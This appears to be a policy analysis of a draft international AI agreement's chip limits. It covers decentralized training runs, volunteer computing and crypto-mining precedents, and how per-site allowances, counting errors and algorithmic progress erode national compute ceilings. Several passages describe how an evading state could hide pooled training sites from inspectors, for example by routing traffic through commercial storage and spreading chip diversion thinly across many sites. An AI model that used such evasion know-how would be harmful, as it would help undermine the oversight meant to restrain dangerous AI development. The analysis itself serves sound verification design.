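The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained conventionally in one place. The FLOP figures come from the same formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues tested all five models the same way.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
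| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, up to 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is a usable model, while the earlier two barely beat guessing, if at all. It also did better than K2 on two science tests and slightly worse on common-sense reasoning tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text. A 2026 model should beat it with the same amount of computation, so pooling may have reduced Covenant-72B's performance even though the two models tied. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison inexact.

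They report that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, with 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of work. They give connection speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. These numbers are hard to reconcile. After compression, each site's update is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the other 19 sites' updates at 500 Mbit/s takes another ten minutes. Either the connections were about ten times faster than stated or the speed limits applied to something smaller than a whole site. If the stated speeds are right, the chips would have been computing a little over 60% of the time, which an evader willing to wait longer could accept.

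Every participant in the run needed the equivalent of an eight-chip B200 server, which is just over the MIRI draft's limit, so all of them would have had to register. The sites exchanged results through a commercial storage service, Cloudflare R2, and never contacted each other directly. An inspector looking for the other sites in one site's connection records would therefore mostly find connections to Cloudflare.

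A more recent run used weaker machines. In 2026, Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer graphics cards, and their reported throughput implies that together they were about as fast as 40 H100s. The system achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 system. The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is small but above the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would begin to require approval.

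### What is lost as sites multiply

Each additional site trains a separate copy of the model, and the copies drift apart between exchanges. Averaging them recovers only part of the work. The main evidence on the size of this loss comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Epoch AI calculates from their results that going from one copy to eight is as costly as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss factor for M copies is

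1.5^(log₈ M).

This gives 1.8 for 20 copies, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. The 1,000 sites with 15 H100s each from the earlier example would then need about three days instead of 19 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP's worth of training, so a loss of this size would provide little protection.

However, 1,000 copies is far beyond the eight from which this loss was extrapolated, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. Google's newer results suggest it is smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found no consistent difference in test scores between conventional training and training with eight copies, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. This may still be consistent with the factor of 1.5, because 50% more computation may raise test scores by only about a point, which is within the noise of such tests.

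Exchanging updates also becomes harder with many sites. In Covenant-72B, every site downloads every other site's update. With 1,000 sites and the same model, each site would download nearly 2,000 GB per round, which takes almost nine hours at 500 Mbit/s. A central server that averages the updates, like Google's syncer, avoids this, but investigators who found that server would be able to identify the other sites.

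Memory is a second constraint, since each site normally has to hold the whole model. Conventional training stores three numbers per parameter, including the parameter itself. DiLoCo adds another two, which increases the total by two thirds. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues reduced the increase to about 2% by keeping most of the extra numbers in the server's ordinary memory and fetching those for each fragment in turn. Lidin and colleagues also moved data in and out of ordinary memory during their run. So the extra storage that pooling requires need not count against the MIRI draft's memory limit.

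Pluralis-8B's developers avoided the constraint altogether by splitting the model into seven stages, with each machine holding only one. The machines passed intermediate results to each other for every small batch of text. This would normally overwhelm an internet connection, but the developers compressed the results about a hundredfold. The arrangement suits wider models better, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

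Training can work with unreliable machines. Machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times and left it 607 times. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated machines that differed tenfold in speed and suffered only when fewer than about 85% took part in the averaging. Covenant-72B also faced the risk that participants might submit useless or copied work for a reward, so a program tested samples of their contributions to see whether they improved the model. A government running its own hidden sites would have less trouble with both problems, because it could buy identical servers and would not need to check strangers' work.

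### The gap to the largest runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is within the range of sizes that Epoch AI compared, so it did not narrow the gap. The difference in chips is similar, as the largest data centers held about 300,000 H100-equivalents and Covenant-72B used about 300 at a time on average.

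Covenant-72B also used less computation than more modest projects. In August 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives the planned length as about three months. The run uses eleven of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 systems and should total about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (虎嗅网, 2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu. That is between five and six times Covenant-72B's total, but Marin also has about six times as many chips, of the same generation. By the figures in the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant-72B's run would have taken nearly as long as Marin's, about eleven or twelve weeks, so each of its pooled chips did roughly as much arithmetic as each of Marin's should do. Most of the difference between the two runs therefore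 comes from the number of chips, though the comparison is rough because models like Marin's tend to use chips less efficiently and some of the pooled arithmetic is lost in averaging.

Epoch AI reaches the same view about the field in general. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit compression. Stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same connections. Training it would take about 64 times as much computation, because a larger model also needs more text. Exchanging data during training could add another factor of four. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI expects some techniques to fail at that scale, but it does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle.

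Epoch AI does expect finding enough chips to be an obstacle. The computation used in the largest internet training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up after five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last so long. By comparing today's networks with volunteer computing and Bitcoin mining, it estimates that future runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more computation, or about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and concludes that internet training will not catch up this decade. Events since then are consistent with that doubt. At twentyfold growth a year, someone should have trained a model over the internet with more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026.

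This forecast is about groups that have to persuade strangers to lend them hardware. A state that has kept chips off the register already owns its hardware, so the forecast is less reassuring for an agreement on chips than it sounds. The comparison with the frontier is also irrelevant if the agreement sets a fixed ceiling. Breaking the MIRI draft's ban would take only about twice as many FLOP as were used to train Covenant-72B.

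### Work that is easier to spread out

Running a finished model needs much less coordination than training one. A site that holds a copy can answer requests by itself, and 1,000 sites can answer 1,000 times as many requests as one, with no loss from averaging. If the model is too large for one site, several sites can each hold some of its layers. Participants in SYNTHETIC-2, a project run by the company Prime Intellect, did this to generate training data on scattered machines.

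Reinforcement learning also divides well across sites. Developers use it to improve a model that has already learned from text, particularly its reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the best attempts. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which separate sites can do without contacting each other. The sites send back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient, and download the updated model from time to time. They don't have to wait for each update, because training still works when the attempts come from a version two to five updates old.

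Prime Intellect used machines at separate sites to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. It was the largest distributed reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI had found by December 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, using four times as much computation as the machines that trained the model on those attempts. About 80% of the computation was therefore work that small sites can do alone.

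The sites can also be smaller than in ordinary training. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so a single H100 can just hold it, whereas training it would take roughly 450 to 540 GB. An owner with one or two chips could therefore contribute fully to this run, though they could contribute little to one like Covenant-72B. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3.

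## What volunteer computing and cryptocurrency mining show about pooling

Epoch AI used volunteer computing and cryptocurrency mining to estimate how large training runs over the internet could become. These are the two largest cases of private owners pooling scattered hardware for one purpose. At their peaks, the protein-simulation project Folding@home had over a million devices, and the cryptocurrency Ethereum had perhaps 20 million graphics cards. Both did work that splits into independent pieces, so they are better evidence of how much hardware someone could gather than of what that hardware could train.

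### Volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people let scientists use their computers when the machines would otherwise be idle. Most projects use BOINC, free software that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes how it works:

1. The volunteer installs a program, which contacts a project's server and describes the computer's hardware.
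2. The server picks a job that suits the machine and sends the input files.
3. The computer works on the job without contacting any other volunteer's machine.
4. It uploads the result and asks for another job.

The volunteer's computer always starts the exchange and uses the ordinary web protocol, so it can work behind most firewalls.

In 2018 about 700,000 devices were taking part in volunteer computing, and their combined speed averaged 93 petaflops. By the 16-bit measure used for AI chips, 94 H100s have the same speed, but an H100 is much slower with the longer numbers that scientific programs often need. Volunteer computing is cheap for scientists because volunteers pay for machines and electricity. Anderson estimates that a typical project spends $100,000 a year to run at about one petaflop and would pay Amazon's cloud service $42 million for the same speed. He considers the method less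 suitable for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or a lot of communication relative to computing.

Folding@home has its own software but hands out jobs in much the same way. It simulates how proteins fold, which could take a single computer thousands of years. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) explain in *Folding@home* how the project divided the problem. A simple protein folds when it crosses a single energy barrier, and each attempt to cross is independent of the others. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, a thousand computers that each simulate a tenth of a microsecond cover 100 microseconds between them, and the protein should fold in about ten of the simulations. Scientists can calculate the folding rate from that count. The method is less efficient for proteins that must cross several barriers in turn, because many short simulations get past only the first.

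### The surge of 2020

Folding@home began working on the coronavirus in early 2020. More than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review and happy new year 2021*. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report growth from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. They put the peak speed at 1.01 exaflops, or 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP per second, five times the peak of the fastest supercomputer at the time.

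Nobody could measure that speed directly, because the machines contacted the servers only at the start and end of a job. The researchers counted the devices that took part over three days and assumed a low speed for each:

280,000 graphics cards × 3.53 trillion + 4.8 million processor cores × 0.0127 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^18.

The small difference from 1.01 is probably due to rounding. The 3.53 trillion figure converts the cards' work into the number of operations per second an ordinary processor would need to match it. The cards themselves were assumed to perform 1.67 trillion operations per second, for a total of 0.47 exaflops, or about 470 H100s. If every card had been as fast as Nvidia's GTX 980 from 2014, at 5 trillion operations per second, together they would have equalled about 1,400 H100s.

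Folding@home's website showed higher speeds. Its *Project Timeline* gives about 1.5 exaflops for 25 March 2020, and the website's figure reached 2.43 exaflops in April. The website counted every device that had returned work in the last 50 days (Shilov 2020, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*). The total could therefore include many devices that had already left.

By about the start of July the figure was below 1.6 exaflops. A volunteer complained in *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum, that this was "a full exaflop under the peak". Because of the 50-day window, volunteers must have begun leaving well before the figure fell. Others in the thread blamed the weak economy, summer heat and servers that could not supply jobs fast enough. One of the largest contributors seems to have been a group of about 10,000 machines in Amazon's cloud, so home computers did not account for the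 whole surge. In another thread, *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a volunteer wrote in 2025 that there had mostly been between 8,000 and 12,000 active users since the pandemic surge ended. This is not directly comparable with the earlier million, because one user can have many devices.

Projects also have to check the results, because some machines make mistakes and some volunteers cheat to earn credit. BOINC can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result only if the two results match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third computer. Processors round numbers differently, so projects either allow small differences or send both copies to the same type of machine. This duplication wastes half the computing power. *SETI@home* (2025), about a project that searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, describes a less wasteful method. Once a computer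 has returned several correct results in a row, the server duplicates its work only occasionally. Anderson says this removes nearly all of the waste.

### How a mining pool divides work and pays

Cryptocurrency miners have a reason to keep their machines running as long as their income exceeds the electricity bill. McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, describes Ethereum mining as a guessing contest. Computers tried numbers until one found a number that met the rules, and its owner could then add the next block of transactions to the public ledger and collect a reward. The software adjusted the difficulty so that someone succeeded about every 13 seconds.

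A typical graphics card made about 52 million guesses per second. Shortly before mining ended, the whole network made 871 trillion, according to De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*. The owner of one card would have waited nearly seven years, on average, for a reward:

(871 × 10^12) ÷ (52 × 10^6) × 13 seconds ≈ 218 million seconds.

Most small miners therefore joined pools. A pool's server gives its members different numbers to try, and they report near misses as well as correct guesses. Near misses are far more common, so they show how much work each member has done. When a member finds a correct number, the pool collects the reward, keeps a fee and divides the rest in proportion to the near misses each member reported. The server can check each near miss with a single quick calculation, so it doesn't need to duplicate work.

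De Vries estimates that Ethereum miners together earned about $22.1 million a day in the final week. A typical card would have earned about $1.30 a day and used about 30 cents' worth of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

### How many graphics cards Ethereum had

Nobody counted the cards, but anyone could estimate their combined speed from the public ledger, by dividing the number of guesses needed for a block by the seconds between blocks. Cryptonewz's *Post Merge* (2022) quotes Ki Young Ju, the head of the data company CryptoQuant, who put the speed in May 2022 at 1.06 × 10^15 guesses per second. McDonald's figures give the speed of one card. Typical hardware made 480,000 guesses per second for each watt of power, and the median card used 109 watts, which comes to about 52 million. The estimate is then

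(1.06 × 10^15) ÷ (52 × 10^6) ≈ 20 million cards.

The result depends heavily on the assumed card. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) gives an equivalent in Nvidia RTX 3080 cards, which implies about 95 million guesses per second per card. De Vries gives 132 million for the top model, the RTX 3090 Ti.

| If every card were | Guesses per second | Cards in May 2022 | Cards just before mining ended |
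|---|---|---|---|
| A typical card | 52 million | 20 million | 17 million |
| An RTX 3080 | 95 million | 11 million | 9 million |
| An RTX 3090 Ti | 132 million | 8 million | 7 million |

Tom's Hardware thinks the real number of cards just before Ethereum mining ended was nearer 20 million, because many were older and slower. Purchases also suggest a higher number. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides the $15 billion by an average price of $1,056 and gets about 14.2 million cards bought between late 2020 and early 2022, in addition to those miners already had.

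Special-purpose machines did an unknown share of the mining, so these estimates could be too high. One of the best of these machines did the work of 48 typical graphics cards. *Close to the metal* explains that ordinary graphics cards stayed competitive because Ethereum's mining algorithm was limited mainly by memory access, where special-purpose chips had less of an advantage.

Even at the GTX 980's 5 trillion operations per second, 20 million cards would have had the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s, 20 times the national limit of 5,000 in the earlier example. But this would be an expensive way to get computing power. McDonald estimates that Ethereum mining drew 3.3 gigawatts at its peak, about 20 times as much as 100,000 H100s would need. At $22.1 million a day, miners would have received about $220 a day for each H100's worth of cards, enough to buy an H100 at 2025 prices in about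 five months. Faster cards would make the comparison less extreme, but a sponsor with that much money would probably do better to buy AI chips if it could get them.

### Where the cards went

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which does not reward computing power. De Vries reports that two related currencies, Ethereum Classic and EthereumPoW, initially absorbed a quarter of the network's guessing speed and still had a fifth a month later. They could not support much more, because Ethereum Classic paid its miners only about $0.5 million a day. In a Tom's Hardware test, an RTX 3090 that had earned about $2.80 a day before the switch earned about $0.65 afterwards, less than the $0.80 its electricity cost.

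Some miners had already sold their cards, and PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that many models had halved in price since the start of the year. Other cards may have gone into cloud computing, AI or gaming, but De Vries notes that nobody can track former mining hardware to its new use. The public ledger had provided a running estimate of how much hardware was mining. That estimate ended in a single day, although the cards still existed. An evader training a model in secret would not publish such an estimate at all.

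### What mining bans show about finding small sites

China banned cryptocurrency mining in the spring of 2021, after hosting most of the world's Bitcoin mining for years. Bitcoin miners use special-purpose machines that cannot train AI models, so the ban is evidence only about finding sites.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in participating pools. In their data, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021 and was back above 20% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month, so much of it had probably kept running while the miners used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. An industry estimate from late 2025 put China's share at about 14% of a much larger world total.

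The Chinese government could enter buildings and cut off electricity, yet it did not end cryptocurrency mining on its own territory. Foreign inspectors would have less power. However, some local officials may have known about the mining sites and tolerated them, in which case the problem was enforcement rather than detection.

Electricity records can expose miners who steal power, because theft leaves a gap between what a substation supplies and what customers' meters record. Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, found miners stealing power at nearly 14,000 premises between 2020 and August 2025. Miners who pay for their electricity show up only as higher consumption, and for a small site the increase is modest. McDonald estimates that a machine with six graphics cards draws about 750 watts, a little over half the average use of an American household.

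### Independent work and shared models

Training a model over the internet differs from both kinds of work because the participants are all changing the same model.

| | Protein simulation | Ethereum mining | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to start | A job from the server | Details of the next block | The latest shared model |
| Sent back | The result of one simulation | A number | Changes to the whole model, often several GB even when compressed |
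| Memory needed | That of an ordinary home computer | A few GB | Usually 14 to 17 bytes for every parameter |
| How to check the work | Repeat the job | One quick calculation | Test whether the model improves |

Most of the cards that mined Ethereum had too little memory to train a large model in the usual way. Two common cards, Nvidia's RTX 3070 and AMD's RX 580, have 8 GB each, enough to train a model with about half a billion parameters. A machine with six of them could train one with about 3 billion if the model were split among the cards. Adding more machines would not raise that limit unless developers also split the model across machines, as they did for Pluralis-8B.

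Some protein research also needs repeated exchange of results, and Folding@home's scientists did not always give that work to volunteers. For the coronavirus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues first ran 22 rounds of 22 short simulations in Microsoft's cloud, using the results of each round to choose the starting points for the next. One slow computer could have delayed every later round. The team then gave volunteers a varied set of the resulting protein shapes as starting points for independent simulations.

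Volunteer computing is a closer precedent for generating attempts at problems in reinforcement learning, or for answering users' requests with a finished model, because neither requires machines to wait for each other.

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B relied on sites with at least eight data center chips each, not on the kind of hardware that volunteers and Ethereum miners had. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards, but it was only about an eighth the size of Covenant-72B. Anyone planning a large hidden run would therefore have more use for a few hundred owners of eight-chip servers than for a million gamers with consumer graphics cards.

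## How small site allowances add up to a national total

If each of n sites may hold up to t chips without reporting them, the whole country may hold

total = n × t.

When t is 16 H100-equivalents, 100 sites may hold a total of 1,600 and 10,000 sites may hold 160,000. A per-site limit fixes t but not the number of sites, n, so the permitted total grows with every new site. Under a national limit of 5,000, as in the earlier example, 312 sites with full allowances would hold 4,992. A 313th full site would push the total over the national limit, even though every site was within its own limit.

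The site allowances add up to the number of chips that can lie outside the register, even though their owners may not lawfully pool them. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power, so most of it is easy to track. Barnett warns that the remainder could still undermine an agreement if it were large enough in absolute terms for a big training run.

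### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips needed for a run is

chips = C / (s × u × T × e),

where

- C is the size of the run in FLOP;
- s is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second;
- u is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice;
- T is the length of the run in seconds;
- e is pooling efficiency, the share of the work that survives when the chips are at separate sites. It is 1 if nothing is lost.

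Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, s is 2 × 10^15 and u is 0.5, so one H100 can complete 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in two years (63.1 million seconds). The table gives the number of H100s needed to reach each of three targets in that time.

| Size of run (FLOP) | No pooling loss (e = 1) | Half lost (e = 0.5) | Three quarters lost (e = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 | 32 | 63 |
| 10^25 | 158 | 317 | 634 |
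| 10^26 | 1,584 | 3,169 | 6,338 |

Halving the time doubles every number in the table. At full efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about as many chips as 100 sites are together allowed to hold without registering.

Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The extrapolated loss factor in the section on training, 1.5^(log₈ M), gives an efficiency of 0.64 for 10 sites, 0.41 for 100 and 0.26 for 1,000. By this formula, doubling the number of sites still raises their combined useful output by about 75%, so adding sites always increases the total. Rahman modelled pooled sites below the registration threshold and found that they could exceed proposed training limits, though at steeply rising cost.

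To match the purpose of the site limit, a national limit would have to keep the banned 10^24 FLOP out of reach for two years. By the same formula, a whole country could then have only 16 unaccounted H100s at full efficiency, or 63 if pooling wasted three quarters of the work. Today's records are far too imprecise for a limit that low. A limit of 5,000 would allow 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years at full efficiency and 7.9 × 10^25 at one quarter. A national limit in the thousands could therefore prevent only runs roughly a hundred times larger than those the MIRI draft bans.

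Improving an existing model takes fewer chips. Under the draft agreement discussed in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, people could keep using models that predate the agreement, however large. The draft would ban post-training, the further training of a finished model, only above 10^23 FLOP. A single site with 16 H100s could reach that level in 73 days. Memory might be a tighter constraint than compute. Barnett puts the top open models at around 1,000 GB, which just fits in the memory of 16 H100s but leaves too little room to train all the parameters in the usual way.

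### How counting errors add up

The total n × t applies most directly to exempt sites, where nobody counts the chips. At registered sites, inspectors compare the chips they find with the records, and honest mistakes affect the result.

Suppose a country has 10,000 registered sites. At each one, inspectors subtract the number of chips they find from the number on record. The difference should be zero if nobody has taken any chips, but misread serial numbers and late paperwork cause errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (σ) of 5 chips. The inspectors raise an alarm if the difference at a site is more than 16 chips.

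If the errors are independent, a surplus at one site tends to cancel a shortfall at another. The standard deviation of the national total is then

σ × √n = 5 × √10,000 = 500 chips,

rather than the 50,000 that would result if every site erred by 5 in the same direction. Deliberate diversion does not cancel. If someone takes d chips from every site, the loss is n × d, so it grows in proportion to the number of sites while the honest error grows only with the square root. With 10,000 sites, the national total is 100 times as sensitive to an evenly spread loss as the count at any one site.

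The site alarm is set at 16 missing chips, or 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 standard deviations. An equally strict national alarm would be set at 3.2 × 500 = 1,600 missing chips. Each test would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.07%, so about seven of 10,000 honest sites would still trigger false alarms.

| What happened | Chips lost | Expected site alarms | Chance of a national alarm | Chance if there is also a shared error |
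|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 3,000 sites each lost 1 chip | 3,000 | 9 | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| Every site lost 3 chips | 30,000 | 47 | nearly 100% | 99.7% |
| One site lost 400 chips | 400 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.09% |

In the second case, inspectors who test only individual sites would see nine alarms instead of seven and have no reason to suspect anything. The national total would almost certainly expose the loss. In the third case, they might notice that 47 alarms are too many, but only by counting alarms across all the sites, which is already a crude national test.

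In the last case, by contrast, one site loses 400 chips, which is 25 times its allowance. Anyone who counted the chips there would find the loss, but it is less than one standard deviation of the national total, so at that level it looks like ordinary error.

The final column shows what happens if the records at all sites share a mistake. For example, a chipmaker's sales data might list chips as delivered before they arrive. Suppose this shifts the count by a similar amount everywhere, and inspectors know the size of the shift only to within a standard deviation, b, of half a chip per site. The standard deviation of the total becomes

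√(n × σ² + n² × b²) = √(250,000 + 25,000,000) ≈ 5,025 chips,

and the national alarm has to rise from 1,600 to about 16,000 to avoid accusing honest states. Half a chip makes almost no difference at a single site, but across the country it hides the 3,000 missing chips completely. With these numbers the shared error outweighs the independent errors once there are more than σ² ÷ b² = 100 sites. Counting each site more carefully would then help very little if the inspectors still relied on the same faulty records. They would do better to investigate a sample of sites thoroughly, estimate the shared error and correct for it. Nuclear inspectors face similar arithmetic when they balance a plant's records against its material.

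Imperfect counting also makes it hard for a cheating state to use the whole allowance at registered sites. If a site has lost 16 chips, its measured shortfall will exceed 16 about half the time, so a state that took 16 chips from each of the 10,000 sites would set off about 5,000 alarms. It could leave 16 chips at each of 10,000 exempt sites without setting off any. An exemption of 16 chips is therefore looser than a tolerance of 16.

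### Whether the allowance should be 16 or 64

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one reader argued that 16 H100s was too low. The reader took the largest training runs to be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and assumed that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, the 16-bit speed, at half utilization. Sixteen of them would need

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds,

or 1,981 years, far longer than anyone expects a ban to last. Since runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it safe to allow smaller ones. If the aim was to keep an unregistered site 50 years away from the frontier, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, the limit could be about 64 H100s.

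MIRI replied that an evader would probably use the faster 8-bit numbers, which alone would reduce the reader's answer to 32. But most of the disagreement was about the target, because the reader had in mind one 500 times as large as MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

MIRI agrees that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. It still argues for a much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take and current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model than it does now. MIRI describes its ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence.

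The 64-chip calculation assumes that one site works alone and would need 50 years. If sites can pool their chips, the allowance gives much less protection. On the reader's assumptions, a hundred such sites would need only six months if pooling caused no loss of efficiency. Raising the allowance from 16 to 64 chips also quadruples the national total, to 640,000 chips across 10,000 sites, regardless of what size of run is considered dangerous. A single site with 64 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in six months.

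A better argument for a higher allowance is that it would be easier to enforce. MIRI itself expects enforcement to be difficult at 16 chips. If inspectors could find most sites with more than 64 chips but few with 17 to 64, the 16-chip limit would mainly constrain honest owners. It would still have some value, because a 40-chip site would be illegal and employees could report it.

### Why a limit fixed in chips weakens over time

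Faster chips do not weaken a limit stated in H100-equivalents, since each counts for more. Better algorithms do, because the same chips can then train a more capable model. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, the number of chips needed after y years is

chips(y) = chips(0) ÷ g^y.

A limit has to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. Researchers disagree widely about g. MIRI's post on the thresholds cites an older estimate of about 3, based on data from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 or 60 from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how it averages the results.

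| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | What a limit of 16 would have to become after one year | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^26 does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate | 3-fold | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The two MIRI figures measure how quickly developers find ways to match existing abilities with less computation. For each level of ability, the post identifies the models that reached it with less computation than any before them and fits a line through them over time. It forecast a 20-fold fall in the computation needed over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

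A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The reader expected an estimate without these two models to be close to the older estimates. Negotiators setting chip limits would presumably start from the known method that needs the least computation to reach an ability, which has less waste to remove. The lower rates may therefore be the better guide, but even a threefold fall in the computation needed would reduce a 16-chip limit to about five within a year.

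Progress may also be slower for small runs than for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become more useful as runs grow. Davidson illustrates this with invented gains of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25 FLOP. If the pattern holds, an isolated site gains less from new algorithms than the estimates suggest. Pooled sites would gain more because they can do larger runs together.

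In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run.

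According to the earlier table, performing 10^26 FLOP over two years takes between 1,584 and 6,338 H100s. A state with 5,000 unaccounted chips could therefore have enough for a training run as large as those used to train some of the best models of 2026. It would also need methods like Anthropic's, which are not all public, and chips for the experiments that precede such a run. Even so, Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

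Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread over small sites than ordinary training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. Those gains still took computation, so better algorithms alone don't explain them.

The disclosure started an argument on LessWrong about international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that the effect depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require, and that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest. The user guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken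 about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but thought that even if this is right, newer methods could reduce the computation needed for a similar model to about 10^26 FLOP.

Lawmakers can respond by lowering their thresholds. 机器之心 notes that California and New York both apply their frontier model rules starting at 10^26 FLOP, and that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. A limit on chips is harder to lower repeatedly, because each reduction covers more owners and smaller sites. Barnett expects the approach to eventually become infeasible if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

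The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. Inspectors at monitored facilities would probably allow only methods that predate the agreement, but they could not check this at exempt sites. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the computation needed would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold.

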